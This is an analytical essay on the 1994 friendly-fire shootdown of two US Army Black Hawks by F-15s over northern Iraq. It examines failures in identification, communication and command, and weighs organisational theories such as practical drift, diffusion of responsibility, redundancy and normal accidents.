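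F-16 pilots received the helicopter schedules because their squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them. His pilots trained at low altitude and worried about colliding with a helicopter. F-15s flew higher, so their squadron's leader didn't have that reason to ask for the schedules. The general commanding the task force flew F-16s himself, saw the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron had them. He also rode regularly in the Black Hawks and had the impression that the AWACS was tracking them well. Leveson and colleagues point out that his personal experience gave him a false picture of the system.

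Warnings preceded the shootdown. The F-15 squadron's intelligence section had asked the task force several times for the flight plans of friendly aircraft missing from the schedule, including helicopters, and by the lead pilot's account never got an answer. The squadron's pilots had once intercepted and correctly identified a Russian aircraft that was not on their flow sheet, then learned that the task force staff had known about the flight. Helicopter crews had complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar onto them. The task force's operations officer was aboard on one flight when the Black Hawks' warning equipment went off and the crews took evasive action.

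A separate rule should have kept the two flights apart even without a schedule. No aircraft was to enter the no-fly zone until fighters had swept it for Iraqi aircraft. The helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that they had an exemption, but nobody told the fighter pilots or the AWACS crews about it. The lead F-15 pilot testified that he expected no friendly aircraft because the orders put him first into the zone. The rule then endangered the helicopters, because it gave the pilots a reason to think that any aircraft they met was hostile.

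### Two codes, two frequencies

The Black Hawks left Diyarbakir in Turkey at 0522 Greenwich time, landed at Zakhu an hour later to collect their passengers, and took off at 0654 for Salah ad Din and Irbil, much deeper in the zone than they usually went. They radioed their departure and destination to the AWACS. The two F-15s entered the zone at 0720 to begin the sweep.

The helicopters were still on the en-route radio frequency. Orders required all aircraft in the zone to change to another frequency, but helicopter crews customarily did not, and the en-route controller did not tell these crews to switch. They therefore could not hear the fighters talking to the AWACS. Changing frequency might not have been enough, because the fighters used anti-jamming radios that the helicopters could not match, and the fighters' instructions did not include switching off the anti-jamming mode for Black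 Hawks. The task force commander testified that staff had presented the helicopters' use of the en-route frequency to him as a safety measure because of this incompatibility.

Identification friend or foe should have worked without any conversation. Four modes matter here:

- Mode I was a general code. Aircraft over Turkey used one setting and aircraft in the no-fly zone another. The Black Hawk pilots did not know about the second setting and had always flown in the zone with the first.
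- Mode II was a separate code for each aircraft. The helicopters were sending the right ones, but their codes were missing from the flow sheet, so the fighter pilots had nothing to compare them with.
- Mode III, the type that airliners also use, was off inside the zone.
- Mode IV was encrypted and gave the most reliable proof that an aircraft was friendly.

The fighters queried Modes I and IV. Andrus concluded that they got no Mode I reply because the helicopters had the wrong setting. A later Air Force analysis contradicted him, and GAO agreed with the analysis. On two of the attempts the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving such replies from the helicopters at the time. Either the pilot misremembered his settings or something kept the replies off his display, but tests of his equipment found no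 fault that would explain missing replies.

His account of Mode IV changed. On the day of the shootdown, he stated that his first query had received a positive reply. Nine days later, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and that he had attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Two later queries got no reply. Andrus listed possible causes, including mountains blocking the signal and two helicopters garbling each other's signals, but could not determine which was responsible. Time's *So, Who's to Blame?* reported that Army pilots called as expert witnesses at a later court-martial had discovered a coding glitch. In 1997, GAO still could not explain the missing replies.

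Whatever the cause, the pilot had received one encrypted friendly reply and no reply on two other attempts, and he gave more weight to the missing replies. The friendly reply was stronger evidence, because an Iraqi helicopter would have had great difficulty producing it.

### What the AWACS crew could see

At 0722 the lead pilot reported a slow, low contact and gave its position. The zone controller answered "clean there", meaning he had nothing on his screen at that spot. His report was accurate, because the helicopters were flying through mountains that hid them from the AWACS radar.

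The magnetic tape aboard the AWACS recorded intermittent friendly Mode I and II returns from the helicopters, starting about seven minutes before the shootdown. The returns grew more frequent for three minutes and then were continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together for the crew to have told their returns apart on the screens. The crew therefore had about five minutes to see the helicopters and warn the pilots.

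The lead pilot reported the contact a second time as he closed in. The controller replied "Hits there," meaning he had a radar contact. If the controller had friendly identification returns at that position, as Eflein thinks he may have, he should have replied "paints there", which would have told the pilots that the aircraft was friendly. The mission crew commander, the senior director and both controllers all had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the reported contacts, according to Andrus. He found no evidence that any of them noticed it or responded to it.

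The crew had also removed their own reminder of the helicopters. Earlier in the flight, the surveillance officer had labelled the helicopters' track with an H. When the radar returns faded in the mountains, the computer kept moving the track at the last known speed and direction, so the H moved across the screen with no return under it. The surveillance officer sent an attention arrow to the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds, and the crew dropped the H.

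The senior director, Captain Jim Wang, later gave two reasons for deleting the symbol. The crew assumed that the helicopters had landed, and commanders on the ground were watching a live copy of the display, so he did not want to send them a false position. Deleting the symbol also gave a false picture, though his concern for accuracy is understandable. The crew didn't know where the helicopters were, and the display no longer gave any sign that they were flying. The system had no suitable place for uncertain information and somebody dropped it, as happened with the word "possible" aboard the Vincennes.

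The en-route controller remembered the helicopters but thought they were still near the edge of the zone, where they normally stayed. When they left Zakhu, their crews had told him they were going to "Lima", a code name for a town. He did not know which town it meant and did not look it up. After the shootdown, he looked for the list of code names and found it in the surveillance section of the aircraft.

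### Who was responsible for the helicopters

The investigators asked the AWACS crew this question and got conflicting answers. Leveson and colleagues report that the surveillance staff said they were responsible for the area south of the 36th parallel and the controllers for everything north of it. The controllers thought surveillance had to track and identify unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the controllers' view, giving surveillance the job of tracking unknown aircraft throughout the no-fly zone. But the Black Hawks had been known aircraft until the crew lost them, and it was not obvious who was responsible for them after that.

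The two controllers had not settled the matter between themselves either. A fighter entering the zone passed from the en-route controller to the zone controller. Helicopters stayed with the en-route controller, because they usually flew only a few miles into Iraq before returning, and handing them over twice seemed a waste of effort. On 14 April the zone controller was therefore talking to the fighters without knowing that the helicopters were in his area. Scott Snook, who wrote a book on the accident, blames a broken console that had kept the two controllers from sitting side by side. Leveson and colleagues object that crews kept helicopters with the en-route controller even when the two sat together.

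Eflein quotes testimony from the pre-trial hearing that standard practice did not require the crew to check the helicopters' identification codes, because helicopters "were not considered as 'aircraft'" within the day's package of flights. The senior director did not know whether the helicopters were supposed to change their Mode I setting on entering Iraq. Andrus found that neither the controllers nor the Airborne Command Element considered the helicopters an integral part of the air operation.

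All of these witnesses faced possible courts-martial and so had reason to minimise their duties, but their accounts are believable on this point because they agree with how crews had worked before the accident. According to Andrus, other aircraft normally learned a helicopter's route and times only if the AWACS crew heard them by radio and passed them on. He also found that AWACS crews did not routinely pass them on.

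### A few seconds over the helicopters

The F-15 pilots now had to identify the contacts by eye. The lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, flew down into a valley at about 450 knots. By his own estimate, he passed 1,000 feet to one side of the first helicopter and 500 feet above it, and looked at it for three or four seconds. In four seconds at that speed, an F-15 covers half a nautical mile. He was also trying to avoid hitting the ground and worrying about fire from below. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, passed about 2,000 feet from the second helicopter and had two or three seconds to look. Andrus judged that neither pilot was likely to have made out the helicopters' markings at such speeds and distances.

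Wickson decided that they were Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had external fuel tanks on stubby wings, which looked much like a Hind's weapon mounts, and none of the pilots' training pictures showed a Black Hawk with these tanks. The color should have made him doubt this, because Iraqi Hinds were desert tan and the Black Hawks were dark green. He also had experience with Black Hawks, having been a liaison officer with the Army and parachuted from them. He saw no Iraqi flag. He told GAO that the helicopters could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds, but he had assumed they were Iraqi because of where they were.

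Wickson announced two Hinds and asked May to confirm. May answered "tally two". He testified that this meant only that he saw two helicopters, and said, "I did not identify them as hostile--I did not identify them as friendly." He had expected Hinds because Wickson had said so, and he saw nothing to contradict it. Wickson took the reply as agreement on the type as well as the number. The zone controller added "copy Hinds", which only acknowledged the message but may have sounded like a third person agreeing on the type.

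The second look was supposed to be an independent check. But Wickson told May what he thought the helicopters were when he asked him to confirm, so both identifications depended on Wickson's glimpse. This was a common-mode error, like the false descent reported aboard the Vincennes. May commanded the squadron and was an instructor, so his failure to say he was unsure carried particular weight. He told GAO that in hindsight they should have made another pass.

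At about 0729 Wickson radioed the AWACS that the fighters were "engaged". He tried the electronic query once more, got no reply, and at 0730 fired a radar-guided missile from about four nautical miles. It destroyed the rear helicopter seven seconds later. May then shot down the other with a heat-seeking missile.

The rules of engagement allowed pilots to destroy any Iraqi military aircraft in the zone once they had identified it, even if it had done nothing hostile. Wickson testified that once he had no doubt the helicopters were Hinds, shooting them down was the next step. Eflein thinks such rules were inappropriate by 1994. No Iraqi helicopter had entered the zone since the ban began, and the last Iraqi jet had entered fifteen months earlier. In Bosnia, pilots enforcing a similar ban had to warn an intruder repeatedly and get permission from a headquarters in Italy. Her criticism is sound,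 but the pilots also failed to follow the rules they had, which required a positive identification. Neither man had seen enough to make one.

The pilots had no tactical need to hurry. The helicopters were doing about 130 knots and heading away from the security zone. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before Iraqi helicopters could have escaped across the 36th parallel. The task force commander suspected that the pilots hurried to get a shootdown before F-16s arrived. F-16 squadrons had scored the operation's only previous shootdown and all those over Bosnia, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. He thought Wickson and May would have lost their chance if they had consulted anyone. The pilots never gave this as their reason, so it remains his inference.

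### The officer who could have stopped it

The Airborne Command Element in Provide Comfort was a major or lieutenant colonel who mostly reacted to events, whereas in a war a colonel or general held the job and managed the air battle. He was still the director of operations' "eyes and ears" on the AWACS. Under the standing orders, his direction was final, and pilots were to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him as soon as possible, and to the AWACS crew only if he was unavailable. He would then inform the mission director, who would inform the director of operations. Officials told GAO that this procedure was meant to slow down an encounter while headquarters checked the facts.

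F-15 pilots had tested that authority about a week before the shootdown, apparently on 7 April, when two of them prepared to attack an Iraqi fighter that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The Airborne Command Element on duty, a different officer from the one on 14 April, overheard them. He had determined that the Iraqi was outside the zone, and he suspected a trap in which one aircraft would lure the Americans toward others. He told the pilots to "knock off" the intercept. When they did not answer, he called several more times, then ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. They returned to the patrol point.

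That evening several F-15 pilots, including the two he had stopped, asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations backed him and told the F-15 representative at the next meeting of unit commanders that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. GAO could not confirm that May, then the F-15 squadron's commander, attended the meeting. Officials insisted that every fighter pilot in the operation knew about the incident.

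On 14 April Wickson and May did not report their intercept to the Airborne Command Element, but he heard their exchange with the zone controller and did not intervene. He told the board that when he heard the visual identification call he began working out a plan, because he too was thinking of an Iraqi trap. He believed the pilots had not yet committed to an attack, and he had no idea they would act so fast. He had expected them at least to tell the AWACS what they intended or to ask for guidance.

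Parts of this explanation are sound. The AWACS crew could not hear the second radio, on which Wickson told May to arm his weapons and told him which helicopter to shoot. The word "engaged" left it unclear whether the fighters were attacking or defending themselves, and the first missile followed about a minute later. But the officer on duty a week earlier had also suspected a trap, and he had stopped the intercept first. To order a hold, it was enough to know that two fighters were closing on aircraft nobody had identified, and that the fighters had not asked for instructions. The order did not require a finished plan, or even knowledge that the helicopters were American.

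The sources disagree about whether the pilots needed approval from the Airborne Command Element. Leveson and colleagues write that Wickson should have waited for his approval before firing. Eflein found that pilots did not need clearance from the AWACS, and GAO says that they had to report to him and that he could stop an attack, but not that they needed his permission first. If Eflein and GAO are right, the safeguard worked only if he spoke up, and his silence allowed the attack to continue.

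The board's report described his position very differently. It cited as fact a former air component commander's statement that the Airborne Command Element "had no decision-making authority". That commander had left the post several days before the shootdown. The director of operations had told the board that he had delegated urgent decisions to these officers, including the power to bring the entire day's mission home. The report omitted his testimony and that of others who agreed with him. The board justified this by saying that the statement came from the commander, who it believed was the source of all authority over the air component's operations.

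The board also left out the pilots' failure to report. Its legal adviser told GAO that this had not seemed significant, because the Airborne Command Element already knew about the intercept and the pilots had reason to think he was listening. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had no authority, because if he could decide nothing, his listening in was no substitute for a report that was supposed to reach the director of operations. The board did not know about the order given after the "knock off" incident, which would have made the pilots' failure to report look more serious.

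GAO found it difficult to predict whether the outcome would have been different if the pilots had contacted the Airborne Command Element directly. He did not have the day's helicopter plans, so he might also have believed the helicopters were Hinds. But GAO was considering the effect of a report the pilots failed to make, not of an order from him. An order might have worked, since the pilots on 7 April had obeyed a firm command after ignoring several calls. If Wickson and May had pulled back, their radar returns would probably have separated from those of the helicopters, giving the AWACS crew another chance to see the friendly codes.

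The first of the three questions has a clear answer, because people aboard the AWACS and at Incirlik knew that Black Hawks were flying. The other two are harder to answer because the integrating role was split. The senior director and his controllers had to track who was in the air, while the Airborne Command Element had the power to stop an attack. He had a working radio and perhaps several minutes to act after the first report, though much less time once the pilots had reported that the helicopters were Hinds. He could also have asked the crew around him whether any friendly helicopters were out.

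### One trial, and hundreds of corrections

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Seven belonged to or worked with the AWACS, and investigators charged five of them, including the Airborne Command Element, with dereliction of duty. Only Wang went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. The other four charged received letters of reprimand. The investigators cleared the mission director, who had done everything required of him. In all, ten of the 14 received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no adverse action.

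May faced charges of negligent homicide as well as dereliction, but the officer who conducted his hearing recommended dropping them. He thought Wickson had probably announced the engagement before May answered "tally two", which would have relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Another officer had advised against homicide charges for the AWACS crew because the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. In both cases, a mistake reduced the responsibility of people whose job had been to catch it. Both pilots received reprimands.

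GAO thought a fuller board report might have affected these decisions by raising more questions about the pilots and the Airborne Command Element. It found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the cases, but the Department of Defense refused to let it interview the officers who had decided them. In August 1995, six days after a hearing in Congress, the Air Force Chief of Staff added critical letters to the records of seven officers, who did not include the Airborne Command Element. He barred both pilots from flying duties for three years, and barred Wang and the two controllers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

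The task force began making changes within a day of the shootdown. It put helicopter flight times on the daily order, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and defined the AWACS crew's responsibilities more fully. Black Hawks got radios that could reach the fighters, and ground crews painted white stripes on their rotor blades. Before entering the zone, every aircraft now needed spoken confirmation that its Mode IV worked. The task force also got an F-15 pilot on its staff, which its commander had requested several times before the accident.

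The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews, and by August 1996 it had increased their number from 28 to 40. A special task force of more than 120 people concluded that the shootdown did not point to a wider problem in the service. It blamed the individual crews, saying that the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture and that the pilots had misidentified their target. A team that began assessing Provide Comfort itself on 31 May 1994, about seven weeks after the accident, made over 40 recommendations, and a second team made another 166 in October 1995.

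## After 1994: theories of why no one stepped in, and the objections to them

An Air Force task force blamed the individual crews for the 1994 shootdown. Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had once come under friendly fire himself. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) argues that nearly everyone involved behaved as people in their positions normally do. If he is right, replacing those people would have made the operation little safer, and the explanation must lie in how their work fitted together.

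### From the cockpit to the task force

Snook analyzes the accident level by level, starting with why the pilots saw Iraqi Hinds. He considers what was visible, what they expected and what they wanted to see. They saw the helicopters for only a few seconds, so their expectations could easily shape what they saw. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the pilots had drawn pistols and live ammunition that morning, taken off their wedding rings and collected notes promising a reward to anyone who returned a downed airman. They had trained to recognize helicopters from photographs the Army had taken from the ground, an angle fighter pilots rarely see. May had shot down a Hind in the 1991 Gulf War, but from so far away that he never saw it. A patrol over Iraq was also a rare chance of combat for a peacetime pilot.

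This explains why the pilots misidentified the helicopters better than it explains why they attacked so quickly. A pilot who is convinced he is looking at a Hind can still make another pass, or report to the officer specified in his orders. Snook attributes the speed of the attack partly to defensive reactions that fighter pilots practise until they are automatic, but that is hard to reconcile with a slow target flying away from them.

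At the next level, Snook asks why the AWACS crew failed to intervene. One reason he gives is that it was a weak team whose members had barely trained together. The other concerns "social redundancy", the idea that several people watching the same thing back one another up. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010) uses the term for the benefit an Apache attack helicopter gets from having two pilots. Snook calls it a fallacy in the AWACS case. Several people aboard could have warned the fighters, but each could also assume that someone else was keeping track of the helicopters, so the crew had fewer safeguards than its size suggested.

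Snook then asks why the task force never integrated the helicopters into its air operations. Any organisation that divides its work must then coordinate it, which it can do through common rules, a shared schedule or direct conversation. The helicopter crews followed different rules on codes and frequencies, and the fighter pilots' schedule left the helicopters out. That left conversation, but the two sets of pilots could not hear each other.

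### Practical drift as a sequence

None of these levels explains how the operation came to be in such a state after three years without an accident. Snook's answer is practical drift, which he defines as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It develops in stages:

1. Planners write rules for units that will have to work closely together. In northern Iraq the rules covered radio frequencies, identification codes and the order in which aircraft entered the zone.
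2. Operations begin, and on most days the units hardly affect one another. Following every rule takes effort and brings no visible benefit.
3. Each unit adapts to its own task. Helicopter crews keep one code and one frequency throughout the flight, and controllers stop handing helicopters over. New arrivals learn this as the normal way to work.
4. One day the units depend on each other again. Each acts as if the others still followed the written rules, and nobody finds out in time that they don't.

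The last stage can endanger people who have kept to the rules. The F-15 pilots relied on the order that put them first into the zone, while the helicopter crews relied on an exemption the pilots had never heard of. Snook also expects the cycle to repeat, because commanders respond to an accident by writing stricter rules, which are even more of a burden in quiet times and give people more reason to work around them. The reviews of Provide Comfort produced more than 200 recommendations, so a follow-up a few years later would have been a good test of this prediction.

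In a related theory, which *Rasmussen and practical drift* summarises, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation moving within three limits: it must not cost too much, overload its staff or become unsafe. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to reduce their workload, so both push the organisation towards the safety limit, which nobody can see clearly until they have crossed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and described the "normalization of deviance". *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) contrasts her theory, in which people notice a danger and gradually come to treat it as normal, with Snook's, in which they loosen a rule because it is locally inconvenient. Snook's theory fits the controllers' handling of helicopters, but Vaughan's better describes how commanders dealt with the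 complaints that fighters kept locking their radar onto the Black Hawks.

Leveson's own publications differ on how often the helicopters flew deep into the zone, which also affects how well practical drift fits. In the 2002 paper, Leveson and colleagues write that the crews' practice appeared safe until the day the helicopters flew deeper into the zone and stayed longer than usual. *Engineering a Safer World* describes such deep flights as frequent throughout the previous three years. If they were rare, the AWACS crews' practice worked within its usual limits and failed outside them. If they were frequent, the crews had repeatedly taken the same risk, and the only rare event was that a pair of fighters met the helicopters and misidentified them. Snook's theory can accommodate either version, but the second makes the practice look much less reasonable.

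### Conflicting pictures of the airspace

Leveson and colleagues explain the accident as a loss of control. At each level, from the cockpit to the task force commander, someone had to enforce a safety condition, such as not firing at friendly aircraft. This requires an accurate picture of the situation, the authority to change it, and reports that show whether the change worked. On 14 April, people at every level had different pictures of the situation and acted on them.

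The F-15 pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone, because almost everyone had told them so. The helicopter crews believed that the AWACS crew was tracking them and used the same code names for destinations as they did. The controllers and the task force commander also had mistaken beliefs about the situation. Any two of these people could have discovered the conflict by comparing what they believed, but they had few occasions to do so. The fighter and helicopter organisations had no common superior below the task force commander, and no one from the helicopter detachment had attended the air component's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

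The radios show how such a gap develops. The Army and the Air Force had modernised their equipment at different rates, which Leveson calls asynchronous evolution. One of the two Black Hawks carried the same type of anti-jamming radio as the fighters. But *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the air component had refused to provide the cryptographic support needed to synchronise it, because not all the Army's helicopters had that type.

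Responsibilities overlapped in some places and were missing in others. Staff had shortened the rules of engagement in briefings, and some pilots no longer knew that they had to consider whether an aircraft was in distress or carrying a defector. Some also believed they could decide on their own to fire when a threat was imminent. A Hind hardly posed such a threat to an F-15. One expert said it could do so only if the F-15 was almost stationary in front of it.

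This approach is useful because it shows which simple remedies would have failed. The helicopter crews should have changed frequency, but they still could not have talked to the fighters, for reasons that lay with people well above them. An investigator who looks only at the cockpit will conclude just that the crews should have changed frequency.

Its weakness is that it fits almost any accident. If people died, some safety condition did not hold, and an analyst can always find somebody who should have enforced it. Leveson and colleagues list dozens of flaws without saying which mattered most, and they include the silence of the Airborne Command Element, the officer who could have called off the attack, as just one of them. They also call commanders' lack of awareness a key factor, yet they report that flight-discipline incidents had caused so many close calls that the operation held a group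 safety meeting about them a week before the shootdown. Commanders evidently knew about part of the problem, and the meeting did not fix it.

### When several people could speak up

Snook's argument about the AWACS crew rests on experiments that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané ran in the 1960s. In one, students joined a discussion over an intercom and heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure. According to The Decision Lab's *Diffusion of Responsibility*, 85% helped when they thought nobody else was listening, and 31% when they believed others were. In another experiment, smoke came under the door of a waiting room. According to *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of people who were alone reported it. If people in groups of three had each reacted independently and just as readily, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups, but somebody did in only 38%. When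 the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons why no one in a group steps in. In diffusion of responsibility, people know that someone should act but leave it to the others. In pluralistic ignorance, each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both can occur in a room, but only diffusion of responsibility can occur over an intercom that hides everyone's reactions.

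General Andrus found no evidence that anyone aboard the AWACS had noticed the helicopters' friendly codes during the intercept. Diffusion of responsibility can therefore explain at most why nobody was looking, since people who haven't noticed a warning can't be waiting for someone else to pass it on. Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible, because the crew heard colleagues acknowledge each radio call without alarm. The Airborne Command Element did know about the intercept, but he expected the pilots to ask him for guidance, and they carried on without it. That comes closer to diffusion of responsibility. Commander Carlson of the Sides is a clearer example of pluralistic ignorance, since in 1988 he took Captain Rogers's confidence as evidence that Rogers knew more.

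In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which people can stay silent even when all of them understand the danger. Each of *n* people gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. Suppose each person stays silent with probability *q*. Someone who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless all the others are silent too, so silence is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two options must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one. Hence *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody acts, *q*^*n*, is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

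As an illustration, let acting cost a fifth of what it gains:

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%. The figures depend on the strong assumptions that everyone knows there is an emergency, faces the same cost and benefit, and decides without talking to the others. They also assume that one person's action is enough and that nobody has a special duty to take it. Members of an AWACS crew have different jobs and share an intercom, so the table shows a mechanism but can't be used to estimate anything about 14 April. The mechanism doesn't fully explain the smoke experiment either. For all three people to stay silent 62% of the time, the cost of reporting smoke would have to be about 73% of the benefit,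 which seems far too high when reporting it took only a short walk. Pluralistic ignorance probably accounts for much of the difference.

The game also has an equilibrium in which one particular person always acts and the others rely on him. An integrating role is meant to produce this equilibrium. Everyone else can then reasonably not act, but the group has no protection if that person doesn't act either.

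### Why another pair of eyes may not help

The political scientist Scott Sagan cautioned against automatically responding to a missed warning by adding another person to watch. The United States had rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure.

One danger of adding guards is a common-mode error. Any new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, and one such person can defeat all the others. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) illustrates this with aircraft engines. A plane with four engines is less likely to lose all of them than a plane with two, but more likely to have one catch fire and bring it down. Sagan also expected "social shirking", his term for diffusion of responsibility among guards. The two instructors who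 were taking breaks aboard the AWACS may be an example. People who feel well protected may also take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. The number of infiltrators rises with the number of guards, and rises faster once there are more guards than the managers can supervise. Security improves for a while, then falls before it reaches the intended level, and the managers respond by hiring more guards. Shirking makes this worse. Overcompensation leaves the site more exposed to infiltrators but does not by itself make hiring backfire. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how strong these effects are at a real site, because its inputs were assumptions.

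Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that the result depends heavily on how each added guard is assumed to affect the others. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together would stop an attack 84% of the time, but six would never stop one. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If the loss is only 5%, the force's effectiveness approaches 100% and stays there. Bunn finds the gradual decline more plausible because many sites use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless.

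Bunn adds that adding guards can make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and a larger force might stand and fight. He recommends measuring the effect in mock attacks, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

Other engineers also thought Sagan's warning needed limits. Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. According to *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004), managers often assume that a second component halves the risk of failure. This holds only if the components fail independently, which they rarely do, but a second component usually still lowers the risk.

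The economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability* helps to reconcile these positions for human watchers. In the model, each new team member makes the others less careful. If taking slightly less care saves each of them a lot of effort, they relax only slightly and the larger team is more reliable. If each further reduction in care saves as much effort as the last, they relax so much that the larger team is less reliable, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The model therefore doesn't argue against a second watcher in general, but it is a reason to find out what each watcher will stop doing once there are two.

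### Normal accidents and reliable carriers

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than Sagan. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the operators are. In these systems, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called tight coupling. Interactive complexity requires people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled obedience. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both.

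In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to manage it. Their best-known example was the aircraft carrier, where a young crew with high turnover launches and lands jets on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. Serious accidents were much rarer than these conditions would suggest. The crew followed the formal hierarchy in routine work, but during the most intense flying, authority passed to whoever had the relevant experience. People with overlapping duties watched the same landing and talked constantly. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to suspend flying if he saw a danger. Nobody punished him for a false alarm, and superiors often congratulated him in public if he was right.

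Provide Comfort also divided its work, but its crews treated interruptions very differently. Fighter pilots followed a norm of saying as little as possible on the radio, which, according to *Engineering a Safer World*, discouraged them from checking what a message meant. When an officer stopped an intercept a week before the shootdown, pilots challenged him that evening. That kind of penalty for acting matters a good deal in the volunteer's dilemma. Halving it in the example above reduces the chance that all five people stay silent from 13% to about 6%.

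Carriers have advantages that few other commands share. The crew works in one place and repeats the same operation many times a day, so people see each other's mistakes quickly. In northern Iraq the helicopters and fighters seldom met, and a misunderstanding could last for years without consequences. The carrier studies therefore show that divided roles can work when people are in constant contact, but they are much weaker evidence about units that rarely meet.

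Snook drew on both schools and called the shootdown a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation. It clearly had the complexity of a normal accident: every piece of equipment, except perhaps the IFF, worked as intended, and the fatal problem was in how the pieces combined. It is less clear that the system was tightly coupled, because the fighters had time to go home, refuel and come back. Mostly, the pilots' haste left nobody else time to intervene. Evans made a similar complaint about the captain of the Vincennes.

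### What the uneventful flights show

All these explanations work backwards from an accident. *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's objection that people may depart from procedure just as often when nothing goes wrong. An investigator who looks for departures after an accident will find some and may mistake them for causes. Erik Hollnagel, also a safety researcher, thinks that such departures are usually "a drift to success", in which people learn to handle conditions the rules did not cover.

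The helicopters' Mode I code supports Dekker. Crews flew to Zakhu daily and routinely kept the wrong setting inside the zone. Over three years they made roughly a thousand such trips without a shootdown, so the wrong code cannot have been enough to cause one. If the Air Force's later analysis of the IFF equipment is right, the wrong code did not contribute at all.

But a long run without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A thousand safe trips are still statistically compatible with a risk of about one in 330 per trip. Before the Challenger disaster, seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on 14 of 24 flights, and because no accident followed, managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The seals failed completely when Challenger launched on an unusually cold day. Hollnagel's drift to success and Snook's practical drift may look the same to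 the people involved until conditions change.

To show that drift makes accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare units that had drifted with similar units that had not. Nobody has done this for Provide Comfort, but the operation offers a few rough comparisons. F-15 pilots had correctly identified a Russian aircraft that was missing from their flow sheet, so an incomplete schedule did not inevitably lead to an attack. The F-16 squadron had the helicopter schedules because its leader had asked for them. And a week before the shootdown, another officer serving as Airborne Command Element, under the same rules and confused arrangements, had called off two F-15s.

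That last comparison is imperfect, because he knew the Iraqi aircraft was outside the no-fly zone, whereas his successor on 14 April had no such reason to object. It is still better evidence than the accident alone, and it counts against the idea that the organisation had made silence inevitable.

### Explanation and blame

Some readers find structural theories too forgiving. The theories seem to imply that no one was at fault because everyone behaved normally, even though two men fired missiles at aircraft they had not properly identified. *Fratricide* (Owskey, 1996), a paper by an Air Force officer at the Army War College, states the opposite view in its subtitle, "The Result of Undisciplined Aggressiveness". Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown, wrote a book accusing the government of a cover-up.

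A structural analysis isn't necessarily neutral either. Dotterway wrote that her thesis on the Vincennes was not intended to be judgmental, but her main finding, that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart because the system lacked corrective feedback, supported the captain's own explanation.

Leveson and colleagues reply that their aim is to find conditions somebody could change to prevent another accident, not to determine blame. Their list still includes the mistakes of both F-15 pilots. Conduct can be wrong even when it is predictable. A commander who knows that pilots are eager for combat should plan for it, but the pilots still have to identify their target.

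The structural explanation is stronger where another competent person in the same post would probably have done the same. It is strong for the AWACS crew, because crews did not routinely tell fighters about helicopters, and a different crew might well have failed in the same way. It is weaker for the Airborne Command Element, because a colleague had recently used the authority that he left unused. It is weaker still for the pilots. Their training and the missing schedule made the error more likely, but the rules required a positive identification, and nothing prevented a second pass.

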